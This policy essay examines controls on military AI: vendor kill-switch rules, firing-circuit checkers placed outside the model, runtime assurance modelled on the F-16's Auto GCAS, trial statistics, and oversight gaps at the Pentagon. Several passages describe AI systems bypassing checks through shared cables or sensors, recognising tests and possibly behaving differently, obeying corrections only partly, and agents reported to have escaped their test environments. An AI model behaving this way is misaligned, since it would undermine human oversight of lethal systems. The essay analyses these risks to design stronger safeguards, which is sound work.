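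The California evidence largely rebuts the fear that Anthropic could switch Claude off in the middle of a battle. The appeals court's point about new versions is harder to rebut. A force can test each version and keep the old one in reserve, but no test covers every request that a model might refuse. The contractual ban was a weak safeguard because Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor technically enforce the ban. A force could write the same limits into its own mandates and require suppliers to disclose known failures. That would remove the supplier's veto, but nobody outside the force would hold it to those limits.

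### The rule against vendors disabling systems

The White House memorandum NSPM-11, which also ordered the revision of Directive 3000.09, addresses supply directly. National security agencies must ensure, by contract or other means, that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system on which US forces depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They may grant waivers of up to a year where national security requires it. In practice, agencies need some transition period, as the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude.

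The rule is sensible for updates, because a crew should not learn in combat that a supplier changed its targeting software overnight. Its effect on usage restrictions is less clear. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), takes the rule to mean ending contracts with companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum does not mention such limits, though its phrase "prevent use of" could cover both a contractual ban and a refusal trained into the model. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) omits that phrase and mentions only disabling, degrading or modifying a system without prior approval.

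Prior approval can cause harm if it is slow. A supplier that discovers that its software misclassifies ambulances as troop carriers should be able to get a correction approved within hours, or at least have the force suspend the system in the meantime.

Buyers can also use contracts to secure safeguards. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026) recommends making compliance with the law of war a condition of bidding and giving extra credit for qualities such as traceability. The contract should then require the manufacturer to accept a new legal review whenever an update substantially alters the system, and to make any changes the review finds necessary. A military buyer that insists on approving every update also needs enough qualified people to examine each one.

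## Building limits into the system's architecture

Access control does not help when a system misuses a capability it needs. A loitering munition needs access to its warhead, so permissions alone will not stop it from diving at a bus. An architectural constraint can, because it sits between the software's decision and the physical action and blocks any action outside the limits in the mandate.

### A check outside the model

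Telling an AI model not to attack outside a certain area is the weakest way to set a limit, because the model that might make the mistake also has to apply the rule. Oktenli's Modern War Institute article therefore proposes placing the binding check outside the model, at the point of action.

In one possible design for a munition, the AI picks a target but has no connection to the firing circuit. It can only send a request, with the target's coordinates, to a small separate computer that controls the circuit. That computer gets the munition's position from its own navigation receiver and the time from its own clock. It checks the position, time and target coordinates against limits that the crew loaded before launch. If the mandate requires a person's approval, it also checks that a valid approval is present. It closes the circuit only if every check passes. The AI's confidence is not an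 input, so it cannot change the result, whether the AI is right, mistaken or under an enemy's influence.

Small design errors can undo this protection. A maintenance cable that links the AI to the firing circuit could let the AI bypass the check. If the separate computer takes its position from the AI, it cannot catch the AI's position errors. Each approval has to name one target, expire and work only once, or the software could reuse the approval for a tank against the next vehicle. Even a well-built checker cannot tell whether the object at the coordinates is a tank without recognition software, which can make the same kinds of mistakes as the AI.

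The checker does not require access to the AI's internal workings, so it suits armed forces that buy models they cannot inspect. They can also replace the model without redesigning the checker.

### Holds, locks and interlocks

In its automatic mode, the counter-battery system fires after ten seconds unless an officer cancels. A *hold-and-abort* rule reverses that default. The system prepares the shot, prompts an officer for permission and drops the request if the officer doesn't approve it within a fixed period. The officer may be just as rushed as before, but the system no longer fires when time runs out. Because it now fires only after an officer approves the target, this mode becomes operator-approved.

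The wait for an answer needs a time limit because the facts behind a request go out of date. It also has to come before the dive, while the weapon can still turn away. A munition circling at 900 metres can wait a minute for an answer, which is impossible two seconds from impact.

*Area and time locks* disable the firing circuit outside a set place and period. A time lock should count from launch on its own timer, because an enemy who fakes satellite navigation signals can also falsify the time they carry. A battery that powers only the firing circuit is a cruder backup, because the weapon becomes inert when the battery runs down, whatever the software does.

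A *hardware interlock* physically prevents two conditions from occurring together. In a lift, for example, the doors cannot open while the car is moving. Naval guns commonly have a cut-out that breaks the firing circuit when the barrel points at the ship's own superstructure. Such interlocks are very hard to defeat through software, but they can enforce only limits that a switch or simple sensor can detect.

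### Behaviour when communications fail

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of weapon failure, so designers should plan for a lost link as an ordinary event.

The munition first has to detect that it has lost its link to the operator. A ground station might send a short signal every second, and the munition might treat the link as lost after five missed signals. A shorter limit would cause false alarms whenever a hill blocked the signal, while a longer one would extend the time the munition could act with nobody able to stop it. The munition could then cancel its pending requests, block the warhead, climb to look for a signal, circle for two minutes and fly to a disposal point. If an operator has already approved a target and the approval has not expired, the munition can instead finish that attack without taking on any new authority.

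Sahoo proposes a similar rule for AI agents that work for long periods. At set intervals, the agent sends a summary of its state, and the operator confirms it. If either step fails, the agent may take only reversible actions until contact resumes. In Sahoo's hypothetical surveillance mission, the interval is fifteen minutes. That may be short enough for drones watching a river crossing, but an agent that could order strikes would need a much shorter interval.

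An enemy can exploit any fixed response. If jamming sends every drone home, the enemy can defeat an attack with a jammer, and drones that fly straight back reveal where their crews are. Varying the return route makes the crews harder to find, but the vulnerability to jamming remains a military disadvantage.

### Runtime assurance

The measures so far mostly block a single act, such as firing. Steering a vehicle away from danger is harder, because an aircraft cannot simply stop. *Runtime assurance* switches control from a complex controller to a simpler one when the vehicle comes close to a safety boundary. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard design. A primary controller, which may be a neural network or a human pilot, proposes each movement, and a monitor predicts the result. If the movement is safe, it goes ahead unchanged.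 Otherwise, a backup controller takes over, which is designed only to get the vehicle out of danger.

The design makes the vehicle's safety easier to prove. Civil aviation treats a failure as "extremely improbable" only if it happens less than about once in a billion flight hours, and engineers can seldom show that for a large neural network. They can instead verify the monitor, the switch and the backup, and they do not have to repeat this work when the primary controller changes. Complex controllers do fail. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* reports that a newly designed, high-performance autopilot caused an uncrewed combat aircraft to crash in April 2026.

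The monitor has to act before the vehicle reaches the boundary. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but no driver could stop it. Hobbs and colleagues therefore separate the *constraint set*, which contains every state that breaks no rule at present, from the smaller *safe set*, from which the vehicle can still avoid breaking one. For a drone flying straight at the edge of its permitted area, the distance it needs is

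margin = *v* × *t* + *v*² ÷ 2*a*

Here *v* is the speed, *t* the delay before the backup takes effect and *a* the braking rate. A drone that flies at 40 metres per second, whose backup takes effect after one second and which brakes at 4 metres per second squared, needs 40 + 200 = 240 metres to stop. At half the speed it needs only 70.

Engineers can calculate the safe set in advance or have the monitor simulate the escape manoeuvre continually during flight. Calculating the set in advance requires less onboard computing but becomes impractical for complicated vehicles. Simulation works better when the surroundings change, but its predictions become less reliable the further ahead they reach.

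The backup also needs a safe state to put the vehicle in. A ground robot can stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to fly in circles. Designers must also decide when the primary controller gets control back. Some systems return it as soon as the danger has passed, while others wait for a separate condition, such as a person's approval. Waiting is the better choice for a weapon whose AI has just tried to attack something outside its limits.

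### The F-16's ground collision system

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is an example of runtime assurance in military service. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The system then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

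According to Hobbs and colleagues, the system continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it pulled up now. When that path, plus a safety buffer, touches the terrain on a stored digital map, the system takes control. It always rolls the wings level and then pulls up at five times the force of gravity, because pilots already know this manoeuvre and engineers could verify it beforehand.

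The designers of the ground-collision avoidance system ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third. Preventing collisions came last because pilots can switch the system off, and one said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead them to do so. To find out what pilots would tolerate, researchers in a 1995 study had them fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the designers made the system intervene only when less than 1.5 seconds remained to avoid a crash, by which time an alert pilot would already have acted.

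Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that testing before the system entered service included 141 flight hours and about 1,600 automatic recoveries. The US Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16 fleet in September 2014. The magazine also reports that ground crashes killed two F-16 pilots in the last two months of that year, and that the system saved two others within four months of its introduction.

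The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which developed the system, credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. *Auto GCAS*, by the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, puts the totals at 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* also attributes 75 percent of F-16 deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground and estimates that the system can prevent 98 percent of those crashes. If both figures are right, it could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 deaths. The saves are better evidence than the estimate, because an aircraft diving with an unconscious pilot is fairly certain to crash without intervention.

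The F-35 received the ground collision avoidance system in 2019. Aviation Week reports that the US Navy's Super Hornets and Growlers will also get it, and NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Israel's F-16s will too.

### Why the ground is easier to define than a lawful target

Hobbs and colleagues quote a description of specification, the work of stating exactly what a system must do, as "arguably the biggest bottleneck" in checking autonomous systems. The central specification for Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground, fits in a sentence. The ground stays where the map shows it, an enemy cannot easily disguise it, and hitting it is always wrong. Nobody has managed to specify a lawful target so briefly. A person can become one by picking up a rifle and stop being one by surrendering,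 and the sensors may register neither change. An enemy can also disguise a rocket launcher as a lorry.

A weapon's monitor therefore enforces measurable substitutes, such as a minimum distance of 300 metres from every clinic on a list. It can enforce that distance reliably, but it does not protect a clinic that opened yesterday and is not yet on the list.

A weapon is easier to make safe in one respect, because before it fires it usually only has to hold fire, whereas an F-16 needs a demanding manoeuvre to reach safety. The two also need opposite responses to a failed monitor. The F-16's Auto GCAS stays inactive if a supporting system fails, which leaves a trained pilot in control. An unsupervised munition has nobody to take over, so a failed monitor has to block the attack.

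The off switch does not carry over to weapons either. It helped pilots trust Auto GCAS, but that system mainly protects its users. A lock meant to protect villagers from a gun crew does little good if the crew can turn it off whenever it gets in the way.

### Constraints and defaults for each class

The suitable constraints depend on what people can still do once the system has proposed an action.

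| Class | Most useful constraints | If permission or contact fails |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | No physical route to weapons or ordering systems | Mark the advice as out of date |
| Operator-approved | External check for a single-target approval; a hold while the weapon can still break off | Abort, unless a valid approval already exists |
| Operator-supervised | Area and time locks; a stop button wired directly to the firing circuit | Stop selecting targets, with a narrow exception for urgent defence |
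| Unsupervised | Locks on area, time and number of attacks; separate sensors for the monitor | Break off after any failed check |
| Any class, with an open-ended task | External limits on tools and on combined effects | Take reversible actions only |

The exception for urgent defence matters because an abort default assumes that waiting does little harm. Let *p* be the probability that an object is a real target, *W* the harm from a wrongful attack and *M* the harm from letting a real target go. Holding fire causes less expected harm when

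(1 − *p*) × *W* > *p* × *M*

Suppose *p* is 0.9 and *W* is 10 on an invented scale. For a parked enemy vehicle, *M* might be only 1, because the force can attack it tomorrow. The left side is then 1 and the right side 0.9, so the munition should hold off. For a missile approaching a ship with 200 people aboard, *M* might be 200, which makes the right side 180, and the crew may die if the ship's gun waits for permission that never comes.

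With the same figures, the gun should fire even if *p* is only 0.1, since 9 is less than 20. A gun that fires by default therefore needs strict limits. It might fire without further permission only at objects that fly below 50 metres, travel faster than 250 metres per second and head for the ship, which rules out a cruising airliner or a friendly helicopter. The captain still gives permission, but earlier, by switching the mode on.

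The 2023 directive makes similar allowances. It exempts some operator-supervised weapons from senior review if they defend ships, bases or vehicles against objects such as missiles. For crewed ships and bases, the exemption covers attacks that are urgent or too numerous for a crew to handle one at a time. The directive also states that reducing failures does not mean "never engaging targets". Neither provision supports firing by default in an offensive strike, where the attacker usually chooses when to act.

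### Objections to built-in limits

Checking each action separately can miss harm that builds up over several actions. An agent supplying a brigade's fuel might take a field hospital's trucks one at a time, each with a permitted order, until none are left. One answer is to check the state an order would produce as well as the order itself. If the hospital has nine trucks and needs six, the system allows the first three orders and blocks the fourth.

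*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) develops this idea for cars. The framework tests whether a high-level command would still let the car reach its remaining checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget, whereas earlier work mostly guards against immediate dangers such as collisions. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft design with monitors at four levels, from stabilizing the aircraft to assigning its tasks. These methods catch only the combined effects that someone thought to limit, so an agent with many tools also needs a general cap such as Sahoo's irreversibility budget.

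Separate monitors can also give conflicting commands. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft about to hit the ground and leave its permitted area. Pulling up first may carry it across the boundary. A single integrated monitor can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. With separate monitors, the designers have to rank the dangers in advance.

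Shared sensors are a more serious weakness. If the AI and its monitor both rely on a satellite signal that an enemy has faked, both will wrongly show the munition inside its permitted area. Auto GCAS deals with ordinary faults by checking that its components still respond and that their readings are plausible, but a well-faked signal will also look plausible. The monitor needs at least one source that fails differently, such as an inertial sensor, which tracks movement without outside signals. Its errors accumulate, so the margin has to grow during the flight.

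Sahoo's surveillance scenario shows how much the safeguard depends on a second source of information. An enemy feeds in false data about a valuable target, and three of the eight drones accept it. The control score falls because the commander has not endorsed the drones' assessment. When the commander orders them to disregard the target, one drone complies only partly, and the system restricts all eight to reversible actions. If the commander had seen and believed the same false data, there would have been no disagreement to detect. Because the scenario is invented, it shows how the safeguard should work but is not evidence of how often it would.

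Isolation also has a poor recent record. Reuters reported in December 2026 that two leading AI companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from their test environments. A military designer should assume that an agent may find any connection that exists. This is a reason to prefer physically separate firing circuits to barriers that share a computer or network with the agent.

Constraints also make a system slower and less capable. An automatic check takes a fraction of a second, so most of the delay comes from waiting for people. Oktenli argues that commanders will not trust a fast system in a dangerous place unless they can set firm limits on it. This is plausible for attacks, but in an urgent defence, greater trust does not make up for the seconds lost.

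Margins also reduce the usable space. In a permitted area one kilometre square, the drone that needs 240 metres to stop can fly at full speed only in a central square 520 metres on a side, about 27 percent of the area. At half speed it can use 74 percent. Auto GCAS involves a similar trade-off. It offers pilots a second setting for low flying, with smaller buffers and less protection.

Runtime assurance adds cost, parts that can fail and another opening for cyberattack. Hobbs and colleagues advise against it where a simple controller meets the requirements or where engineers can test the main controller exhaustively. A rocket that only flies to fixed coordinates seldom needs a second computer to supervise its steering.

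## Testing to the standard of the class and monitoring in service

The counter-battery system's 600-metre lock is only as reliable as the trials that measured how far its calculated launch points lie from the real ones. Most built-in limits depend on a measurement like that, and so does any claim that a reviewer will catch an error. Testing provides these measurements before a system enters service, and monitoring shows whether they still hold after the enemy, the season or the software has changed.

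### Verification, validation and the two kinds of trial

*Verification* checks whether a system meets its specification, while *validation* checks whether a system built to that specification does what its users need. Suppose a specification requires a loitering munition to recognise air-defence vehicles in 90 percent of test images, and the munition recognises them in 93 percent. It passes verification, but if every image shows a vehicle in the open while enemy crews park under trees, it fails validation because the specification didn't cover vehicles under trees.

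*Developmental testing* happens while engineers can still change the design. They test one part at a time under controlled conditions, for instance by showing the seeker the same vehicle from 36 angles or cutting the satellite signal at a chosen second. In *operational testing*, ordinary troops use the complete system in realistic conditions, against people playing the enemy. A gunner who has slept four hours and is watching three other screens will run into faults that the engineers never encountered.

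The Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires both kinds of testing for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whichever purchasing route a programme takes. The results must give sufficient confidence that the weapon works as anticipated against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The directive does not set an acceptable failure rate, but it assigns the Pentagon's research chief to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

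### What each class has to show

An advisory system affects the outcome only through its users, so testers need to measure how well people perform with it as well as how accurate it is. They can have analysts label 100 images without the program and then a comparable set with it. Suppose the program would label 90 images in each set correctly and ten incorrectly. Working alone, analysts label 72 of the 90 and eight of the ten correctly. With the program, they label 87 of the 90 correctly but only four of the ten. Their total rises from 80 to 91, but they make three times as many mistakes on the images that the program gets wrong. If most of those ten show ambulances, the program may do more harm than good. Testing the program alone would show that it is 90 percent accurate, but would not reveal either the overall improvement or the added mistakes.

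An operator-approved system attacks a wrong target only if the software proposes it and the reviewer accepts it, so testers have to measure the two together. If 1 percent of proposals are wrong, 1,000 proposals contain about ten errors, which is too few to show how many a reviewer catches, so testers can plant more. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 errors planted among 1,000 proposals, the true catch rate is probably between 71 and 87 percent. At the original 1 percent error rate, between 0.13 and 0.29 percent of all proposals would then end in a wrongly approved strike. This kind of trial overstates the catch rate, because reviewers look harder when one proposal in ten is wrong than when one in a hundred is. Planting errors at the realistic rate gives a more accurate estimate, but reviewers then need to work through 10,000 proposals to meet 100 errors.

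Tests of a supervised system must also record the distribution of times supervisors take to stop it, not just the average. Suppose a diving munition leaves supervisors ten seconds to intervene. If they take seven seconds on average but more than ten in one case out of five, a fifth of the engagements are unsupervised in practice. Testers must also test the stop command separately, including under jamming, because a supervisor who reacts in time still can't stop the system if the signal doesn't arrive.

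For an unsupervised system, the tests have to cover the whole *operating envelope*, the range of environments, targets and enemy actions in which testers consider their results valid. The number of combinations to test grows quickly. Five kinds of terrain, four of weather, three of light, six types of vehicle and four enemy countermeasures make 1,440 combinations, and running each one 300 times would take 432,000 trials. Testers can run fewer trials by choosing a few dozen combinations that together include every pair of conditions. This method finds a fault that appears in fog at dusk, but it may miss one that appears only when the target is also under a camouflage net.

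Narrowing the mandate often takes less work than testing more. If commanders may use the munition only over desert, in clear weather and by day, 24 combinations remain, and testing each 300 times takes 7,200 trials. The munition must then detect when it is outside these conditions. Limiting use to clear weather does little unless an onboard sensor measures visibility and a failed reading blocks the attack. Testers should also cause faults deliberately, by freezing the clock or feeding in a false position, to see whether the locks still work.

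### What a clean record proves

Suppose a munition meets a civilian lorry in each of 300 trials and attacks none of them. Its failure rate need not be zero. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask which value of *p* would bring this probability down to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

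If a system completes *n* trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. This means 300 trials support a bound of about 1 percent, and about 3,000 trials support 0.1 percent. If the true rate were above the bound, testers would have seen at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7 ÷ *n*, so a force that wanted 1 percent would need about 470 trials in total, with no second failure.

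The bound applies to a single encounter with one lorry, and a mission may involve many. If the munition flies past 200 civilian vehicles at a failure rate of 0.1 percent, the probability that it attacks at least one of them is 18 percent. Reducing that probability to about 1 percent requires a failure rate of 1 in 20,000, and 60,000 trials without a failure to support it.

An unsupervised munition needs more trials than a guided missile, which armies buy after a few dozen test firings. Because a person chooses the missile's target, those firings only have to show whether it hits what it was aimed at. Trials of an unsupervised munition must also show that it does not attack anything else, and most of the trials are needed for this second test. Few of them have to be live attacks. Testers can carry the seeker under an aircraft over real traffic and record what it would have attacked, or they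 can use simulation. Simulated results depend on how accurately the simulator models objects such as lorries, so testers need to repeat a sample of the simulated trials outdoors and compare the results.

### Enemies, repeated conditions and updates

The arithmetic holds only if conditions in service match those in the trials, and an enemy has every reason to change them. Suppose flatbed lorries carrying pipes make up one vehicle in 1,000 during the trials and fool the software half of the time. They add only 0.05 percentage points to the failure rate, and there is a 22 percent chance that 3,000 trials will not reveal the weakness. If the enemy discovers it and makes such lorries one vehicle in five, the failure rate rises to 10 percent. Running more random trials is a poor defence compared with using a hostile team that searches for objects that fool the software and gets credit for each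 one it finds.

Trials also carry less weight when they resemble each other. If a team makes 100 passes a day on 30 days, all the passes on one day share the same weather, the same lorries and the same settings. A standard correction for such grouping is

effective *n* = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

where *m* is the number of trials in each group and *r*, between 0 and 1, measures how alike they are. With *r* at 0.2, the team's 3,000 trials carry about as much information as 144 independent ones, and a clean record supports a bound of about 2 percent instead of 0.1 percent. Thirty more days at other sites would teach the testers more than another 3,000 passes in the same week.

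Software updates cause the third difficulty, because trial results apply only to the version that the testers flew. A developer who retrains the recognition software to fix the pipe-lorry problem may make it worse at recognising buses. Strictly, each new version needs a full set of new trials, so a force that updates every fortnight would need 78,000 trials a year to keep its 0.1 percent bound. A more practical method is to run the new version on the recorded sensor data from all earlier trials, examine every case where its output differs, and hold new trials only for what changed. Testers should keep part of the recordings secret from the developers, because otherwise the software gradually becomes good at handling the test set but little else.

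### Language-model agents

A language-model agent can produce different plans from the same order, because the model usually picks each word partly at random. One successful run is therefore weak evidence that the agent is reliable. An agent that succeeds in nine runs out of ten will succeed in five runs in a row only 59 percent of the time. Testers have to repeat every scenario and report the worst runs along with the average.

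Long tasks are harder to test. If an agent planning a brigade's fuel gets each step right 99 percent of the time, it completes 100 steps without a mistake in 37 percent of runs. The real success rate may be higher, since agents often notice and repair their own errors, or lower, if later steps build on an early mistake. Testers cannot tell which from step-by-step accuracy, so they have to run trials to the end of the task. Completing 300 three-day supply operations without a failure takes 900 days of operation, which is feasible only in a simulator that runs many copies at once.

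An agent's behaviour can also change during a task. Sahoo proposes measuring obedience with a *Correction Impact Ratio*, the change in behaviour that follows an order divided by the change the operator intended. To be certified, an agent would have to reach 0.9 for large corrections, such as aborting a mission, and 0.6 for moderate ones. Sahoo warns that an agent that scores 0.95 might fall to 0.4 after hours of working with false data. Testers should therefore measure obedience at the end of a long and confusing exercise as well as at the start.

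Models that recognise tests are a more basic problem. Some recent models state during evaluations that they suspect they are being tested. This does not prove that a model behaves differently when it thinks nobody is testing it. But if it does, and it recognises the trials as tests, 3,000 clean trials are almost no evidence of how it will behave in service, because they all come from the condition in which it behaves well.

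Armed forces can make their tests harder to recognise by replaying real message traffic and using the same equipment in exercises and operations. They can also continue testing in service. Sahoo suggests *control probes*, small, harmless corrections that an agent cannot distinguish from routine commands, such as an order to turn a secondary sensor slightly. A probe cannot show how the agent would respond to an order to call off a strike, and realistic versions of that order are the easiest to recognise as tests. For the most dangerous actions, a force should therefore rely more on limits outside the model than on any test score.

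### Records, drift and retesting

To reconstruct a strike, investigators need the sensor images, the software version, the mode, the mandate in force, the result of each onboard check and every message to and from the operator, with times. If the system is an agent, they also need to know which evidence supported each conclusion. Sahoo's design tags an agent's beliefs with their sources, so that if staff learn that a sensor feed was false, they can find and discard everything that depended on it.

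Weapons that destroy themselves when they attack are especially hard to monitor because their records are destroyed with them. If six unsupervised munitions take off and four attack, the only surviving records come from the two that returned without attacking. A designer can have each munition transmit a short burst of data when it commits to a target, though jamming may block the transmission, or a second drone can film the strikes.

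*Drift* is a gradual change in the surroundings or in performance that makes old test results unreliable, such as when snow arrives or the enemy starts to paint its vehicles. Software can detect some drift by itself, for example when typical confidence scores fall from 0.95 to 0.85, but it can also give wrong labels with high confidence, so people need to check a random sample. If 1 percent of labels were wrong in trials and analysts check 400 labels a week, they should find about four errors. If they investigate whenever they find ten or more, they will have a false alarm in fewer than one week in 100, and they will notice a tripling of the error rate within the first week about three times in four.

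The directive requires the armed services to monitor whether changes in a system's design or operating environment call for more testing. A modified version of an approved autonomous weapon also needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that it falls outside the earlier approval. A series of minor updates can go unreviewed because no single one is substantial, even if together they produce a different system. Testers can prevent this by comparing each version with the last one that went through full trials, rather than with the version just before it.

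### Moving a system to a stricter class

Some changes to a system affect its accuracy and also who decides or whether a person can still intervene. A system changed in this way belongs in a different autonomy class and has to meet that class's standard.

| What monitoring finds | Class before | Class until someone fixes the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has connected a target-ranking program to the artillery network | Advisory | The class that fits what the program can now do |
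| Reviewers approve targets faster than they can look at them, and accept planted errors | Operator-approved | Operator-supervised if they can still stop a strike in time, otherwise unsupervised |
| Stop commands often arrive too late, or one operator now watches eight munitions instead of one | Operator-supervised | Unsupervised |
| A munition keeps searching after it loses its link | Operator-approved or operator-supervised | Unsupervised |
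| An update adds a more autonomous mode | Any | The class of the new mode |

A force can respond by meeting the stricter standard or by removing the cause, for example by going back to one munition per operator. It should suspend the mode until it has done one of these. It needs to set numerical triggers in advance, such as more than one late stop command in 50. Otherwise, few commanders will want to withdraw a weapon after six successful months because an analyst is uneasy about it. Returning to the less strict class should require new trials, since a few weeks without problems may only mean that the enemy was active elsewhere.

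### The Control Quality Score

Sahoo's 2026 paper would reduce much of this monitoring to one running number for AI agents, the *Control Quality Score* (CQS). It equals the lowest of six measurements, each scaled from 0 to 1:

CQS = min(*n*₁, *n*₂, *n*₃, *n*₄, *n*₅, *n*₆)

| Part | What it measures | Alert below |
|---|---|---|
| *n*₁ | How closely the agent's reading of orders matches their intended meaning | 0.7 |
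| *n*₂ | The Correction Impact Ratio, relative to a target value | 0.6 |
| *n*₃ | How closely the agent's confidence in key assessments matches the operator's | 0.6 |
| *n*₄ | The share of the irreversibility budget that is left | 0.3 |
| *n*₅ | How recently the operator confirmed the agent's summary of its state | 0.5 |
| *n*₆ | The share of a group of agents that responds to probes and follows its orders | 0.7 |

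Above 0.8 the mission continues as normal, and between 0.6 and 0.8 the operator checks more often. Below 0.6 the agents may take only reversible actions. Below 0.4 they must also suspend offensive actions and get approval for each step, and below 0.2 they go into their safe state. Any fall below 0.6 leads to a review of what happened, why, and who was responsible.

The proposal's best idea is to use the lowest score rather than the average. If an agent ignored every correction but scored perfectly on everything else, its average would be 0.83 and the mission would continue as normal, but its lowest score would be 0, which would make the agent stop.

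The same rule works badly for the irreversibility budget, because spending a budget is not a loss of control. A drone with a budget of 5 drops below 0.6 once it has used more than 2. It may then take only reversible actions, and its budget freezes, so it cannot use the rest unless the commander grants a new budget. The separate alert at 0.3 comes too late to warn anyone. The budget should either stay out of the score or have its own thresholds.

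It is unclear how the first measurement, *n*₁, could change from minute to minute, as it does in the paper's surveillance scenario. Sahoo defines it through the pre-deployment test on sample orders whose intended meaning operators have written down, and nobody writes down the intended meaning of every order during a battle.

That scenario also departs from the formulas. When one of the eight drones carries out only 40 percent of a correction, the paper gives it 0.67 for *n*₂, which implies a target of 0.6. Five minutes later, it carries out 88 percent of a probe and gets 0.88, which implies a target of 1. With a target of 1 throughout, the overall score would have fallen to 0.40, on the edge of the next level of restriction, rather than 0.58. The score later recovers to 0.86, although the budget measurement had stood at 0.71 and the scenario mentions no new budget. These slips would be easy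 to correct, but they show that nobody has yet run the score on a working system.

Noise can also make the measurements dip. If each of the six has a 5 percent chance of dipping by accident, and the dips are independent, at least one will dip 26 percent of the time. An enemy can cause dips too, by feeding in data that make healthy agents look unreliable. Sahoo calls this *denial of governance* and suggests varying the thresholds at random and keeping them secret. That would make them harder to exploit, but it would also make it harder for a commander to predict when the drones will stop.

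Sahoo acknowledges that the measurements need calibration and may overload operators. A force could start logging most of them now and give each one its own alarm and response. It should not combine them into a score that automatically restricts agents until trials show that low scores precede loss of control often enough to justify the interruptions.

### The Pentagon's capacity to test and monitor

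The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its report *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines how the Pentagon applies its "Responsible AI" policy, which is meant to make AI systems safe and trustworthy. Pentagon officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. GAO asked ten services and agencies about one project each, and the projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI.

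EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* reports that three of the ten respondents did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's outputs in service. The other seven said that monitoring would take place, but they were describing intentions, which are weaker evidence than logs of actual monitoring. Four respondents said that their offices had not identified operational risks, and four said that no requirement for their project matched the Responsible AI tenets. GAO warns that the ten selected projects cannot represent the whole department, and the survey dates from the summer of 2025. Some of the projects may also have been at an early stage, but a project needs to plan its monitoring early because designers have to build in the sensors, storage and data links that monitoring needs.

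Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) also reports that the survey's Marine Corps respondent said Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where much of the sensitive work happens. The Air Force respondent said suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. If testers do not know what data a model was trained on, they cannot rule out that it included their test images, in which case a high score may reflect memorization.

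The office that should help with such problems is understaffed. GAO describes the Responsible AI Division as responsible for building trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Officials thought it was unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The council in which the services share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four components told GAO that they had problems during that period that collaboration would have helped to solve. The Pentagon has accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the division's staffing.

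Independent testing of weapons has shrunk as well. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation judges whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. Under Directive 3000.09, it also approves the operational test plans for autonomous weapons in the largest programmes and sets standards for collecting data after fielding. In May 2025 Defence Secretary Hegseth ordered its staff cut by more than half. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* quotes him as saying that the office performed "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. The cuts removed nearly 100 civilian posts, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

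GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (30 June 2026) found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had taken on more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Legis1 reports that a stoppage on a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months.

Fast-track programmes are the most exposed to gaps in independent oversight. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the office's oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 active programmes on the Pentagon's accelerated purchasing route, although the office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to extend its oversight of them. A drone programme outside the list must still run its own tests, but the service that wants the drone judges the results without the office's independent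 check.

Outsiders can also see less than before. The office removed all its public reports from its website, and in August 2026 two members of Congress demanded an explanation (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). The watchdog group POGO has put copies of the annual reports and oversight lists online, but these do not include new results, such as the number of trials behind a claim that an autonomous weapon is reliable.

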